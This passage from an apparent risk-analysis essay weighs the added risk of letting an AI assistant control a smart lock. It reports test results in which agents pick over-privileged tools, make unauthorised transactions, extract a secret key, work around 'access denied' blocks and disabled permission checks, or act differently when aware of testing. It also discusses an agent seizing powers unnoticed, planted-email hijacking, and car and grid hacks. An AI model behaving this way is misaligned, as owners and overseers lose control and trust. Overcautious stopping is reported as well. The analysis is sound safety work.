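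A natural remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this with the same 544 scenarios and eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They added a note to each tool's description giving its type of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. As a control, they added notes in the same format giving the tool's typical response time. They also tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure.

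The privilege notes lowered the rate of over-privileged use by up to 19.3 percentage points. That largest fall was for Qwen3.5-397B:

| What the agent saw | Used a stronger tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished with weaker tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| The instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
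| Privilege notes and the instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes halved the first figure but hardly changed the other two. Parkinson and colleagues found that the agent mostly tried each weaker tool once, saw it fail, and then used a stronger one. The original measure does not count these cases because the agent had tried every weaker tool, but the stronger tool was still unnecessary, since a second call to any of the weaker ones would have succeeded. The original measure can therefore badly understate the problem. Kimi K2.5 had an over-privileged rate of 18.0%, yet it used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

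Combining the notes with the instruction reduced the use of stronger tools more, since the instruction told the agent what to do after a failure. But Qwen3.5-397B still used a stronger tool in 39.3% of scenarios. The surest way to prevent an assistant from leaving the door unlocked is to withhold the tool that can unlock it.

An agent can also be too cautious to be useful. Without the notes or the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a stronger tool too early in 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the problem. An assistant like this would leave the plumber waiting outside, although the owner could still open the door from her phone.

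These rates depend heavily on the failures built into the test. Parkinson and colleagues repeated the test without failures on three small models. Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% when tools failed. So how often an agent does this in daily use depends partly on how reliable its tools are, which an owner can check in the lock's error log.

### Going beyond what the user authorised

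An agent can use more privilege than it needs without causing harm. In tests with realistic office software, OpenAI counted outcomes that a user would not have wanted, such as unapproved purchases. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a policy that tells the agent when to ask for the user's approval.

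| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

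The same model can misuse one power far more often than another. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions about 13 times as often as it destroyed something. An overall misuse rate is therefore a poor substitute for a rate specific to the new power. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths but had little effect on Astra's, which were already far less frequent.

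Destructive actions are rare in this table, but some cannot be undone. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 describes Sol deleting infrastructure without the user's permission. NeuralTrust says OpenAI attributed such behaviour to the model's greater persistence. Users usually want an agent to keep trying when it meets an obstacle, but this becomes dangerous when the obstacle is there for a reason.

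OpenAI tested this directly by blocking agents partway through a task, for example with an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off the surrounding safeguards. Still, the behaviour resembles what happened when weaker tools failed, and an agent that treats a refusal as a technical fault will look for another way to finish the task.

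Clear limits can reduce misuse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network, some of them resembling the 2026 incidents on live networks. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when it was not told whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when it was told more explicitly that it was. An owner should therefore tell the assistant both when it may open the door and when it may not.

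### Misuse in everyday work

Tests like these deliberately tempt the agent. To sample more ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had the new models redo that step with simulated tools. A monitor then looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). In one flagged task, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages.

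One serious flag in about 1,600 tasks is a low rate, but the simulation may have made Astra look better behaved than it is. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. This awareness probably doesn't explain why Astra did better than Sol, because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags in the tasks where neither model showed it. But both models might behave worse in real use.

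Data from deployed agents avoid that problem but cover only what someone notices. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions. It found the model working around safety checks or faulty permission controls, or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. Anthropic found that the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised.

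Daily use also offers fewer chances to do lasting harm than a test in which every task contains a dangerous option. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. But giving a household assistant control of a lock increases the share of its actions that could do lasting harm, because even though an opened door is easy to close, a burglar could get in first.

### From test rates to the front door

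Suppose the assistant opens the door 150 times a year. At Astra's error rate in OpenAI's simulated coding work (0.063%), the chance of at least one serious error in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00063)¹⁵⁰, or about 9%. At Astra's rate in the office tests without the approval policy (3.4%), the owner should expect about five errors a year. Both rates are for the same model, doing tasks that didn't involve a lock.

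Published rates are therefore more useful for ruling out assumptions than for estimating p. They show that planted text can mislead current agents, that models differ widely, and that failed tools make misuse more likely, but not how often strangers will attack this assistant or how it will handle a rescheduled plumber's visit. They also usually describe agents that already hold the power in question. Measuring marginal risk requires comparing the same agent with and without the power, as Zheng and colleagues did by adding skills.

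Every wrong opening of the lock counts as added risk, because the assistant could not open the door before. If a planted email would have fooled the assistant even without access to the lock, only the extra harm from that access counts.

The owner can estimate the rate of mistakes herself by having the assistant handle realistic requests with the bolt disconnected. If it makes no mistakes in n independent trials, she can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. A hundred trials without a mistake are therefore still consistent with an error rate of 3%, or four to five wrong openings a year. To have the same confidence that the average is no more than one a year, she would need about 450 trials without a mistake. These should include rescheduled visits, vague messages and connection errors, because repeating one easy request 450 times would measure the error rate only for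 that request.

Rehearsals can also include planted emails, though the owner probably won't write them as well as an experienced attacker would. Even with a good estimate of how often such emails succeed, the owner wouldn't know how many to expect, because that depends on whether a burglar would bother to send them.

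## Attacker effort and the argument from existing weaknesses

Connecting the lock to the assistant seems to add almost no risk, because anyone able to exploit the connection already has an easier way in. A burglar can already force the back window with a crowbar, while hijacking the assistant takes a carefully written email that will probably fail. The same argument can be made about nearly any new power. If a firm's accountants already pay forged invoices, for example, an agent that occasionally pays one may not seem to make much difference.

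The strongest form of this argument rests only on the premise that attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want. Adding a harder way to the same result then changes nothing, even if the new route is insecure. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, cites a textbook version of that premise, the "principle of easiest penetration", under which defenders should expect an intruder to use any available means. Defenders usually conclude that they must block every route, but in the argument from existing weaknesses the same premise is used to conclude that one more route hardly matters while an easier one stays open.

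### The cheapest route

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, assumes that a criminal who is after money attacks only if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

E{G} − C > 0

The gain G is an average over all attempts, including failed ones. The cost C covers finding a victim, getting in and turning access into money. For a burglar, C should also include the risk of arrest, priced at what he would pay to avoid it.

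Suppose an attacker wants one result, which is worth V to him. Getting it by the cheapest existing route has an expected cost of c₀, counting failed attempts, and getting it by the new route has an expected cost of c₁. He attacks if V is greater than the lower cost.

| Costs and value | Without the new route | With the new route | What the new route adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| V is below both costs | No attack | No attack | Nothing |
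| c₀ < V and c₀ ≤ c₁ | Attack by the old route | Attack by the old route | Nothing |
| c₁ < V ≤ c₀ | No attack | Attack by the new route | All the harm of the attack |
| c₁ < c₀ < V | Attack by the old route | Attack by the new route | Any difference in harm, and perhaps more frequent attacks |

The argument from existing weaknesses therefore holds for every attacker who would need at least as much effort to use the new route as the old one. It fails if the new route lowers the minimum effort, achieves a result that the old routes could not, or serves attackers who had no usable route before. The attackers to look for are those whose V lies between the effort needed for the new route and the effort needed for the old one, because they had no reason to attack until someone granted the agent the new power.

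A new power can look riskier than it is when attackers switch to it from another route. If ten burglars in a town stop forcing windows and start sending emails, the lock maker will record ten hijacks, but the town will have no more burglaries than before. The invented figure of $40 a year for the household's lock is right only if nobody who came in through the front door would otherwise have used the window. If a quarter of that 0.8% chance came from burglars who would have used the window anyway, connecting the lock adds only a 0.6% chance of a burglary, or $30 a year.

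Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist, proposed in 2002 measuring the security of software by its cost to break, roughly the least that anyone would expect to spend on finding and exploiting a flaw in it. A maker can estimate this cost by offering a reward for new flaws and raising it until somebody claims it. By this measure, a new tool weakens a system only if it offers a cheaper way in than any that already exists. But the cheapest way in depends on who is attacking, so a single number describes a system's security poorly. For example, a local burglar can force a house window in an evening at some risk of arrest, while a criminal on another continent would first have to pay to travel there.

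### Why most weaknesses go unused

Many internet users neglect basic precautions, yet most are not victims most of the time, so attackers don't always find the weakest point. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why. Someone who attacks millions of people at once has to make a profit on average, so a few profitable victims aren't enough. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield.

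Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of victims:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Spam is scalable because sending twice as many messages costs little more, whereas burglary isn't because every house takes another trip. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley says that an attacker who has to work on each victim separately reaches far fewer people, and can make up for it only by choosing victims worth much more than average. Most people aren't worth that effort, so they never face most kinds of attack.

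Finding the right victims is a cost in itself. Suppose only one home in 10,000 has this assistant, a connected lock and something worth stealing, and that a burglar needs one attempt in 20 to succeed because each takes him an evening. Let T be the share of attempts that must succeed and d the share of homes worth attacking. Herley shows that, when d is small, the burglar needs a sign for which

(share of good targets showing the sign) / (share of other homes showing it) ≥ T/d = (1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500.

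Few signs are that informative. By Herley's figures, a mammogram, which doctors have refined for decades, achieves a ratio of about 14.5.

This difficulty protects the household only while each attempt takes a lot of effort. If an attempt takes almost none, one success in 10,000 may be enough. T/d then falls to 1, and the burglar can email everyone without searching first.

Records of software flaws also show that attackers use few of them. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly numbered flaws for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's catalogue of flaws that attackers had exploited held 1,363 entries for 2026, about 1.4% of the company's count for the year, and the company says this share has stayed stable.

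If the total number of flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. Google found that exploitations had grown by almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Poireault (2026) reported in July, in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, that VulnCheck's list held nearly 500 entries for the first half of the year. If the company counted the same way throughout, it added flaws more than twice as fast between July and mid-November than in the first half.

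The percentage is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, shows the total number of flaws beside the number exploited. It leaves out the ratio because more organisations may now issue flaw numbers, which increases the total without making software weaker. The count of exploited flaws also omits attacks that nobody noticed.

A system can be at high risk even when attackers use only a small share of its flaws. In November 2026, VulnCheck and others published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, free software that medical practices use for patient records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries and recorded over 1,000 attacks in 23 days. The attackers used only eight flaws, two of them from earlier in the year, and began using five of them within 24 hours of publication.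 More than nine in ten of the new flaws went unused on the decoys, but a clinic would still be at risk because the attackers got in through the others.

So the 1.4% is good evidence that a typical weakness adds little risk, but poor evidence about any particular one. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has a more useful approach. According to Cornelißen, its June 2026 directive sets out four criteria for assessing each flaw: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already known to exploit the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and whether success gives them partial or full control. A burglar can't reach a weak window over the internet or automate the break-in. But if a lock obeys an AI assistant that reads strangers' email, an attacker can reach it over the internet, easily automate the emails, and gain full control of the door.

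### Three attackers at the front door

Breaking a window gets a burglar into the same house as unlocking the front door, but the burglar has to be there, can break only one window at a time, and leaves broken glass. A planted email that gets the assistant to unlock the door can be sent from anywhere to every home with the same assistant, and it leaves the door undamaged. The email and the lock's record of opening remain as evidence, but an owner who sees no damage may never look for them.

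The table gives invented costs for three kinds of attacker. All include the risk of arrest and the cost of failed attempts.

| Attacker | Value of success | Cheapest existing route | Emailing the assistant | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar from the next street | $1,500 | $800 (the window) | $1,400 | Nothing |
| Former lodger who wants to read private papers unnoticed | $1,000 | $1,600 (the neighbour's spare key) | $700 | He now attacks |
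| Group abroad that sells open doors | $250,000 | None | $100,000 | It now attacks |

The argument from existing weaknesses holds for the burglar, who goes on using the window, but fails for the lodger, who wants to enter unnoticed. Broken glass would show the owner that someone had been inside, and getting the spare key is more trouble than the visit is worth to him. Herley's model also leaves out people like the lodger, because it covers only criminals who want money. Someone with a personal grudge doesn't have to make a profit or choose among millions of victims, and may keep trying at one house.

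The group abroad had no way to force a window. Preparing its attack costs $50,000 and each email costs ten cents, so reaching 500,000 homes costs $100,000 in total. One email in 200 works, so the group can get 2,500 doors opened. It can't steal goods from another continent itself, so it has to sell this access to local thieves, and it finds a buyer for one door in five. At $500 each, the 500 sales bring in $250,000.

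The attack is profitable only at scale. Each home brings in 50 cents on average and costs ten cents, so the group needs 125,000 homes to recover its $50,000. If only 100,000 homes had the assistant, the group would lose $10,000 and presumably not attack. A household's risk therefore depends partly on how many other households have bought the same product. With 500,000 homes and one such campaign a year, each home has a 0.1% chance of a burglary, which adds $5 to its expected loss.

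The weak windows do limit the group's business, because a thief who can force a window for $800 won't pay more than that for an open door. Herley found a similar obstacle in online crime, where getting access is often easier than turning it into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on before the bank notices. Stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the sums they protect. Some of the thieves who buy an open door would otherwise have burgled another house. These thieves add to this household's risk but not to the town's, so the owner and the police could reasonably reach different values for ΔR.

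Suppose the owner now fits a stronger window, which raises the burglar's cost of getting in that way from $800 to $2,000. Without a connected lock, he would give up, since even the spare key costs more than the $1,500 he expects to gain. With a connected lock, he pays $1,400 for the email route and comes in through the front door. The lock added no risk from this burglar while the window was weak, but now it leads to a burglary that would not otherwise happen. An existing weakness can hide the danger of a new power until someone repairs the weakness. An owner who connects the lock because the window is weak should therefore reconsider when she replaces the window.

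She can also look for a defence that costs the attacker something at every home. Herley's software example is a technique that arranges a program's memory differently on each machine, so an attack that works on one may not work on the next. A lock maker could similarly have each owner choose a phrase that must be given before the bolt will move. If finding out the phrase cost the group $20 a home, it would lose money however many homes it attacked, because it makes an average of only 50 cents from each. The former lodger might already know the phrase, so she needs another defence against him, such as a confirmation on her phone.

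### How AI changes the costs

These costs do not stay fixed, and language models are lowering several of them. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe the value of an attack as

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack.

Criminals used to choose between working hard on one rich target and using the same simple attack on millions of people. Carlini and colleagues argue that models let them do both, because a model can adapt an attack to each victim without taking up a person's time. Models' mistakes matter less here than in legitimate work. If a tenth of the attacks fail because the model reported a nonexistent flaw, the criminal loses only about a tenth of the value.

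Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each, which are too obscure for anyone to attack by hand. The model reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were severe. Its fees came to $270, or $90 for each severe flaw, not counting the human work of checking the reports. They judged that this was not yet profitable, because companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for a flaw of this type, and one in a tiny extension would be worth much less. But they expected prices to fall, noting that GPT-4o-mini was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in emails, at less than a hundredth of the price.

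Another experiment measured the cost of what an attacker does after breaking in. A model operating inside a bank's website filled in a $500 transfer with 11 clicks and seven text entries, at a cost of about $3. In practice, the bank would have asked the customer to confirm a payment to a new recipient, so the experiment shows that the labour had become cheap but doesn't establish that the theft would have succeeded.

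Attackers can also improve their tools cheaply. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton (*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, 2025) used 36 hacking puzzles from a contest for high-school students to test an agent built on a small open model. The agent solved 58% of the puzzles on average in a single attempt. With less than $36 of extra computing time and no outside help, they raised this to above 81%. The most effective method was to let the model revise its own instructions after each failure.

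Part of that gain arises because the 58% is for one attempt, while the best result allowed several. School puzzles are also much easier than real targets. But the study explains when an attacker can keep trying. Some targets return to their original state after a failure, while others lock him out or raise an alarm. Wei also notes in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that hacking gives clear feedback, because the attacker either gets in or does not.

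Failed attempts to open a real front door by emailing its owner's AI assistant can leave evidence, since each email stays in the inbox and may warn the owner. This protection is weaker when the assistant is a mass-market product. An attacker can buy the same product, practise on it at home without alerting anyone, and use only what worked. They can't practise in this way for stealing the neighbour's spare key.

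Both studies used models from spring 2025 or earlier, and later evidence suggests that finding flaws has become much easier. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of this year's surge in recorded flaws to searches with AI. The benefit to attackers is less clear. Poireault reports that in the first half of 2026 they exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at roughly 200, even as the number published rose.

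The evidence on whether attackers are getting faster is mixed. VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026, but the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). This is hard to reconcile with VulnCheck's median unless the two companies count different flaws or date the attacks differently. None of these figures measures the price of an attack, so they are weak evidence for any particular value of c₀ or c₁.

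Experts also differ on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, by making it easier to research victims and prepare attacks. It found that criminals were already using AI widely to deceive people, while most AI attacks on software had happened only in research. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck concluded from the 2026 data that, for now, AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Both views can be true, because a company can fix a software flaw before anyone exploits it and still lose money to a fraudulent phone call.

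The added risk of a single tool depends on how much AI reduces the effort an attacker needs to use the new route, compared with the effort the old routes require.

AI can raise the added risk. If a model cut the group's preparation costs from $50,000 to $5,000, the group would need only 12,500 homes to break even instead of 125,000, so owning an unpopular assistant would give much less protection. A model could also read each owner's mail and calendar through the hijacked assistant to find out which houses are empty, a search that Herley considers difficult.

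AI can also lower the cost of exploiting an existing weakness. The owner already controls her lock through the maker's phone app. Suppose breaking into the app's servers costs $500,000, which deters the group, until AI cuts the cost to $20,000. The group would then open the same doors through the app, and the assistant would add nothing to the risk from that group. But the household would be less safe, so a lower ΔR does not always mean greater safety.

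Defenders' use of AI has the reverse effect. If the lock maker uses it to find and fix the flaws in its app, the household becomes safer overall, but the assistant may become the easiest way in. This seems likely to happen with many tools, because a maker can permanently fix a flaw in ordinary code, but no single fix stops a model from acting on planted text. Newer models are less likely to act on such text, which makes that route harder too.

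### When the agent itself is the adversary

An agent pursuing an aim nobody gave it could also choose among routes to that aim. People disagree about whether withholding a power from such an agent helps.

Those who doubt that granting a power adds much risk argue that a sufficiently capable system could take control of an actuator without permission, for instance by breaking into the software that runs it or persuading a person to operate it. Granting the power would then only reduce the effort the system needs. They add that someone may later connect the missing tool by accident or for convenience, so a system that would be dangerous with a power calls for caution even without it.

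The reply is that this trouble is a large part of what protects people. Breaking in takes time, may fail and may attract attention, while an agent that uses a power its owner granted appears to be doing its job. Suppose that seizing control of a lock takes ten steps and that someone has a 5% chance of noticing each one. The chance that someone notices at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With a granted power, the agent needs a single ordinary command, and nobody has a reason to object until the door is open.

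In the cheapest-route model, granting the power reduces c₁ to almost nothing. The sceptics are therefore right only if c₀, the difficulty of seizing the power, is also almost nothing, which would require a system that rarely fails and is unlikely to be caught. As systems become more capable, they may come closer to this, and granting the power would add less risk. But that would be a poor reason to grant it. If an agent could already seize any power it wanted, ΔR would be small because the baseline risk was enormous, and the owner should worry about running the agent at all.

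In OpenAI's tests with blocked tasks, GPT-6 Astra usually stopped at the block but sometimes looked for a way around it. When it did, it was probably trying to finish its task. An agent with a hidden aim might try harder or hide the attempt better.

A power can also make it easier to seize others. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* considers AI agents working inside an AI company risky even with an ordinary researcher's permissions, and much riskier if they also rewrite the systems that enforce those permissions. The equivalent in a household would be an assistant that can change its own settings. Its first use of that power might look harmless, but every later step would take less effort.

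The argument from existing weaknesses doesn't apply to mistakes, because an agent that makes a mistake isn't looking for the easiest way in. An assistant without access to the lock may still misread the plumber's message, but it won't accidentally break into the lock maker's servers to act on the misreading. Once it controls the lock, the same misreading leaves the door open, no matter how easy the back window is to force.

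## Physical cases in which connection changed the severity of a break-in

So far a burglary has cost the household $5,000, whichever way the burglar got in. That is reasonable for one house, but a new connection can also make a break-in worse. It may let the intruder do more harm to his target, or let him reach many targets at once:

severity = harm per target × number of targets one break-in reaches

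Researchers have tested how connection changes the severity of a break-in, using real cars, simulated power grids, and homes and robots controlled by a language model. Criminals have rarely carried out such attacks, so these cases are good evidence of how severe a break-in can get, but not of how often one happens.

### Cutting the brake lines

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that run the engine, brakes, locks and radio, and exchange messages over shared internal networks. Before carmakers connected the brakes to these networks, someone who wanted the brakes to fail had to get to the car and cut a brake line. *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (University of Washington, 2010) describes how Karl Koscher and colleagues plugged their own equipment into a car's internal network and could then stop the engine, falsify the speedometer, and apply or release individual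 brakes regardless of what the driver did.

Critics replied that anyone with that kind of access could already cut the brake lines. This argument from existing weaknesses was a good one, because the harm was much the same either way and each attack reached only one car.

The same research group called the criticism justifiable and looked for ways to break in without direct access. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues examined a mid-priced sedan whose maker had built between 100,000 and 200,000 of them that year. They rated each route by how many cars an attacker could reach through it and how much effort the attack would take to develop.

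| Route into the car | Scale | Effort to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging equipment into the car (the 2010 attack) | Small | Low |
| A CD that installs new software | Small | Medium |
| A doctored song on a CD | Medium | Medium to high |
| A worm that spreads between mechanics' diagnostic devices | Viral | Low |
| An infected phone paired over Bluetooth | Large | Low to medium |
| Guessing the Bluetooth PIN from nearby | Small | Low to medium |
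| Calling the car's built-in phone | Large | Medium to high |

Every route gave the attackers control of the whole car. An attack through the CD player could reach the brakes because carmakers had linked the car's internal networks for ordinary reasons, such as turning up the radio as the car speeds up. Someone assessing the CD player by itself would have seen little danger in it.

The attack by phone used several small flaws in turn. The car could call for help after a crash, and it answered incoming calls. It sent each caller a random challenge, but for about one challenge in 256 it accepted a wrong answer formatted in a particular way. Checkoway and colleagues reported that getting through took 128 calls on average, though it would take 256 if each call had an independent chance. The harmful message took about 14 seconds to send and the car hung up after 12, so they first used their access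 to extend the limit to 60 seconds. They then called again, overflowed a section of memory too small for the message, and had the car download the rest of their software from the internet. In another version, they dialled the car from an office phone and played it a recording from an iPod.

The researchers also took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and sent both a single command, which they limited to a chime for safety. One person could not have cut the brake lines of both cars at the same moment. Computer-controlled brakes added little for an attacker already inside the car, as the critics said, but adding a phone link increased the number of cars one attacker could reach.

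Checkoway and colleagues considered mass brake failure highly speculative and thought theft a more plausible motive. A thief could have thousands of cars report their model and location, choose the valuable ones, and charge other thieves to unlock them. The researchers tested the last stage on their own car. Their software unlocked it, started the engine and bypassed the anti-theft system, and an accomplice drove it forwards and backwards. They stopped there because going further meant breaking the steering lock. They knew of no such attacks by criminals at the time.

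### The Jeep recall

The next researchers to take up the problem, Valasek and Miller, showed that an attacker on the internal network of a Ford and a Toyota could turn the steering wheel, which the 2010 team had not shown. They recount this work in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015). The attack had become possible because carmakers had added automatic parking and lane keeping, which require the steering to accept commands from a computer. Carmakers again objected that the attackers had needed physical access, and Toyota said it was focused on preventing remote attacks.

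Valasek and Miller then compared many vehicles on paper and chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee because it combined a large attack surface, a simple internal layout and many computer-controlled features. They had picked one of the most promising targets they could find, so a typical car may have been harder to attack.

The Jeep's radio had a mobile internet connection and accepted commands without a password. The researchers first reached it over the car's Wi-Fi, which has a range of about 32 metres. They then found that any device on the Sprint mobile network could reach it from anywhere in the country, and they connected from Pittsburgh to a Jeep in St. Louis.

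The radio's main chip could not send messages to the brakes or steering, but it could install new software on a neighbouring chip that could. The neighbouring chip did not check who had written the software. A list of the main chip's permissions would have shown no control over the brakes, though it could gain that control in one extra step. An agent that can edit its own settings raises the same problem.

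Fortune (2015) reported that Valasek and Miller took over a Jeep from miles away while a *Wired* journalist drove it on a highway. Their technical paper describes more limited control than this suggests. They could work the locks and turn signals with ordinary messages. They needed diagnostic messages to disable the brakes or take full control of the steering, and most of the car's computers ignore those messages above about 5 to 10 miles per hour. They noted that an attacker might get around this by faking the car's speed.

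Other design choices also limited the harm. Both the Toyota and the Jeep had a computer with the power to brake, but the same attack did less in the Jeep. The Toyota's braking computer received false messages to brake and real messages not to, and it followed whichever came more often. The Jeep's braking computer detected the conflict and switched off collision prevention.

To estimate how many vehicles they could reach, Valasek and Miller borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. They scanned the network, found 2,695 vehicles and counted how many turned up twice. If a scan covers most of a population, it finds many duplicates, but they found only 21. The estimate was

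2,694² / (21 − 2) ≈ 382,000,

with a range from 292,000 to 471,000. The true number was probably higher, since the maker recalled 1.4 million. The method assumes that every vehicle is equally likely to appear, and the researchers acknowledged that their scan only roughly met its assumptions. They also pointed out that an infected car could search for others and infect them, so an attacker could have written a worm that spread by itself. They did not write one.

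Valasek and Miller had told the maker, Fiat Chrysler, about the open radio service in October 2014 and about the mobile route in May 2015. The company published a software update on 16 July, five days before *Wired* ran its story. Sprint blocked the route within days of the story, and the recall followed.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015) lists 1,416,376 vehicles, but FCA US did not concede that they had a defect. The company argued that an attacker needed physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. An attacker needed these only to develop the attack, which Valasek and Miller did on their own Jeep.

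The company also reported that after Sprint closed the long-range route, an attacker had to come within about 30 metres of a car, and that only the roughly 3% of owners who paid for a Wi-Fi hotspot remained exposed. That left about 42,000 vehicles, which an attacker would have to approach one by one. Sprint changed nothing inside the cars, so the harm an attacker could do to any one of them stayed the same. Real events rarely come closer to an experiment in removing a connection, and nearly all of the reduction in severity came from the drop in the number of cars within reach.

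Blocking the route also worked much faster than repairing the cars. By July 2016, owners and dealers had updated about 80% of the vehicles. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that two years after the recall, 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles (98.6%) had been updated.

The US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into the recall. NHTSA (2015) listed no complaints, crashes, injuries or deaths, although some columns of its form had not yet been filled in. The only incident it recorded was the researchers' demonstration.

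The absence of recorded attacks is stronger evidence against attacks on single cars than against a worm. Suppose the recalled vehicles had spent an average of one year on the road, and that someone would have noticed any attack. If criminals attacked cars one at a time, no attacks in 1.4 million car-years would mean, with 95% confidence, fewer than about two attacks per million cars a year. But a worm would hit hundreds of thousands of cars in one event, so the relevant sample for a worm is the roughly three years since the first of these vehicles left the factory. Three years without an attack are consistent with a yearly chance as high as 63%, since even then there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), though nobody thinks the yearly chance was that high.

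### Many appliances on one power grid

An attacker who hijacks one water heater might leave its owner with a cold shower. Blacking out a region used to require damaging the grid's equipment or breaking into its control systems, which power companies guard and often keep off the internet. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, studied what an attacker could do instead by hijacking many heaters and air conditioners that their owners control over the internet.

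Grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, and they plan for the demand they can predict. If thousands of appliances switch on together, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. Generators automatically speed up again to meet a small rise in demand, but if the frequency falls too far before they do, protective switches disconnect them to prevent damage, which leaves even less power available.

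A smaller rise can also cause trouble by overloading a power line. The laws of physics determine how the extra electricity divides among the lines, and the operator has little control over this in the first moments. If one line overloads and shuts off, its load moves to other lines, which may then overload too.

Soltan and colleagues simulated the first kind of failure on a small model of the western American grid with 315 megawatts of demand. They simulated the second using detailed data from the Polish grid at two summer peaks. The table counts every hijacked device as an air conditioner that uses one kilowatt.

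| Simulated grid | Change in demand | Devices needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small western model | About 30% more | 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Poland, 2004 | 1% more | 180,000 | One line fails, no outage |
| Poland, 2004 | 10% more | 1.8 million | 11 lines fail, 46% of demand loses power |
| Poland, 2008 | 1% more | 210,000 | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand loses power |
| Poland, 2008 | Shifted between places, no overall rise | 80,000 | 77 lines fail, 85% of demand loses power |

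These results show a threshold effect. In the small western model, about 69,000 air conditioners could be too few to disconnect the generators when the grid had plenty of heavy spinning machinery, whose inertia slows any change in frequency. With about 21,000 more of the same devices, 90,000 in all, everything shut down.

Write H(n) for the harm an attacker can do with n devices. The harm that one more device adds is

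H(n + 1) − H(n),

which is almost zero below the threshold and enormous at it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker needs exactly 100,000 water heaters to cause a blackout costing $1 billion. A tester who hijacks one heater, or even 50,000, finds next to nothing. The 100,000th adds $1 billion. Dividing the cost equally gives $10,000 per heater, but no single heater ever adds that amount.

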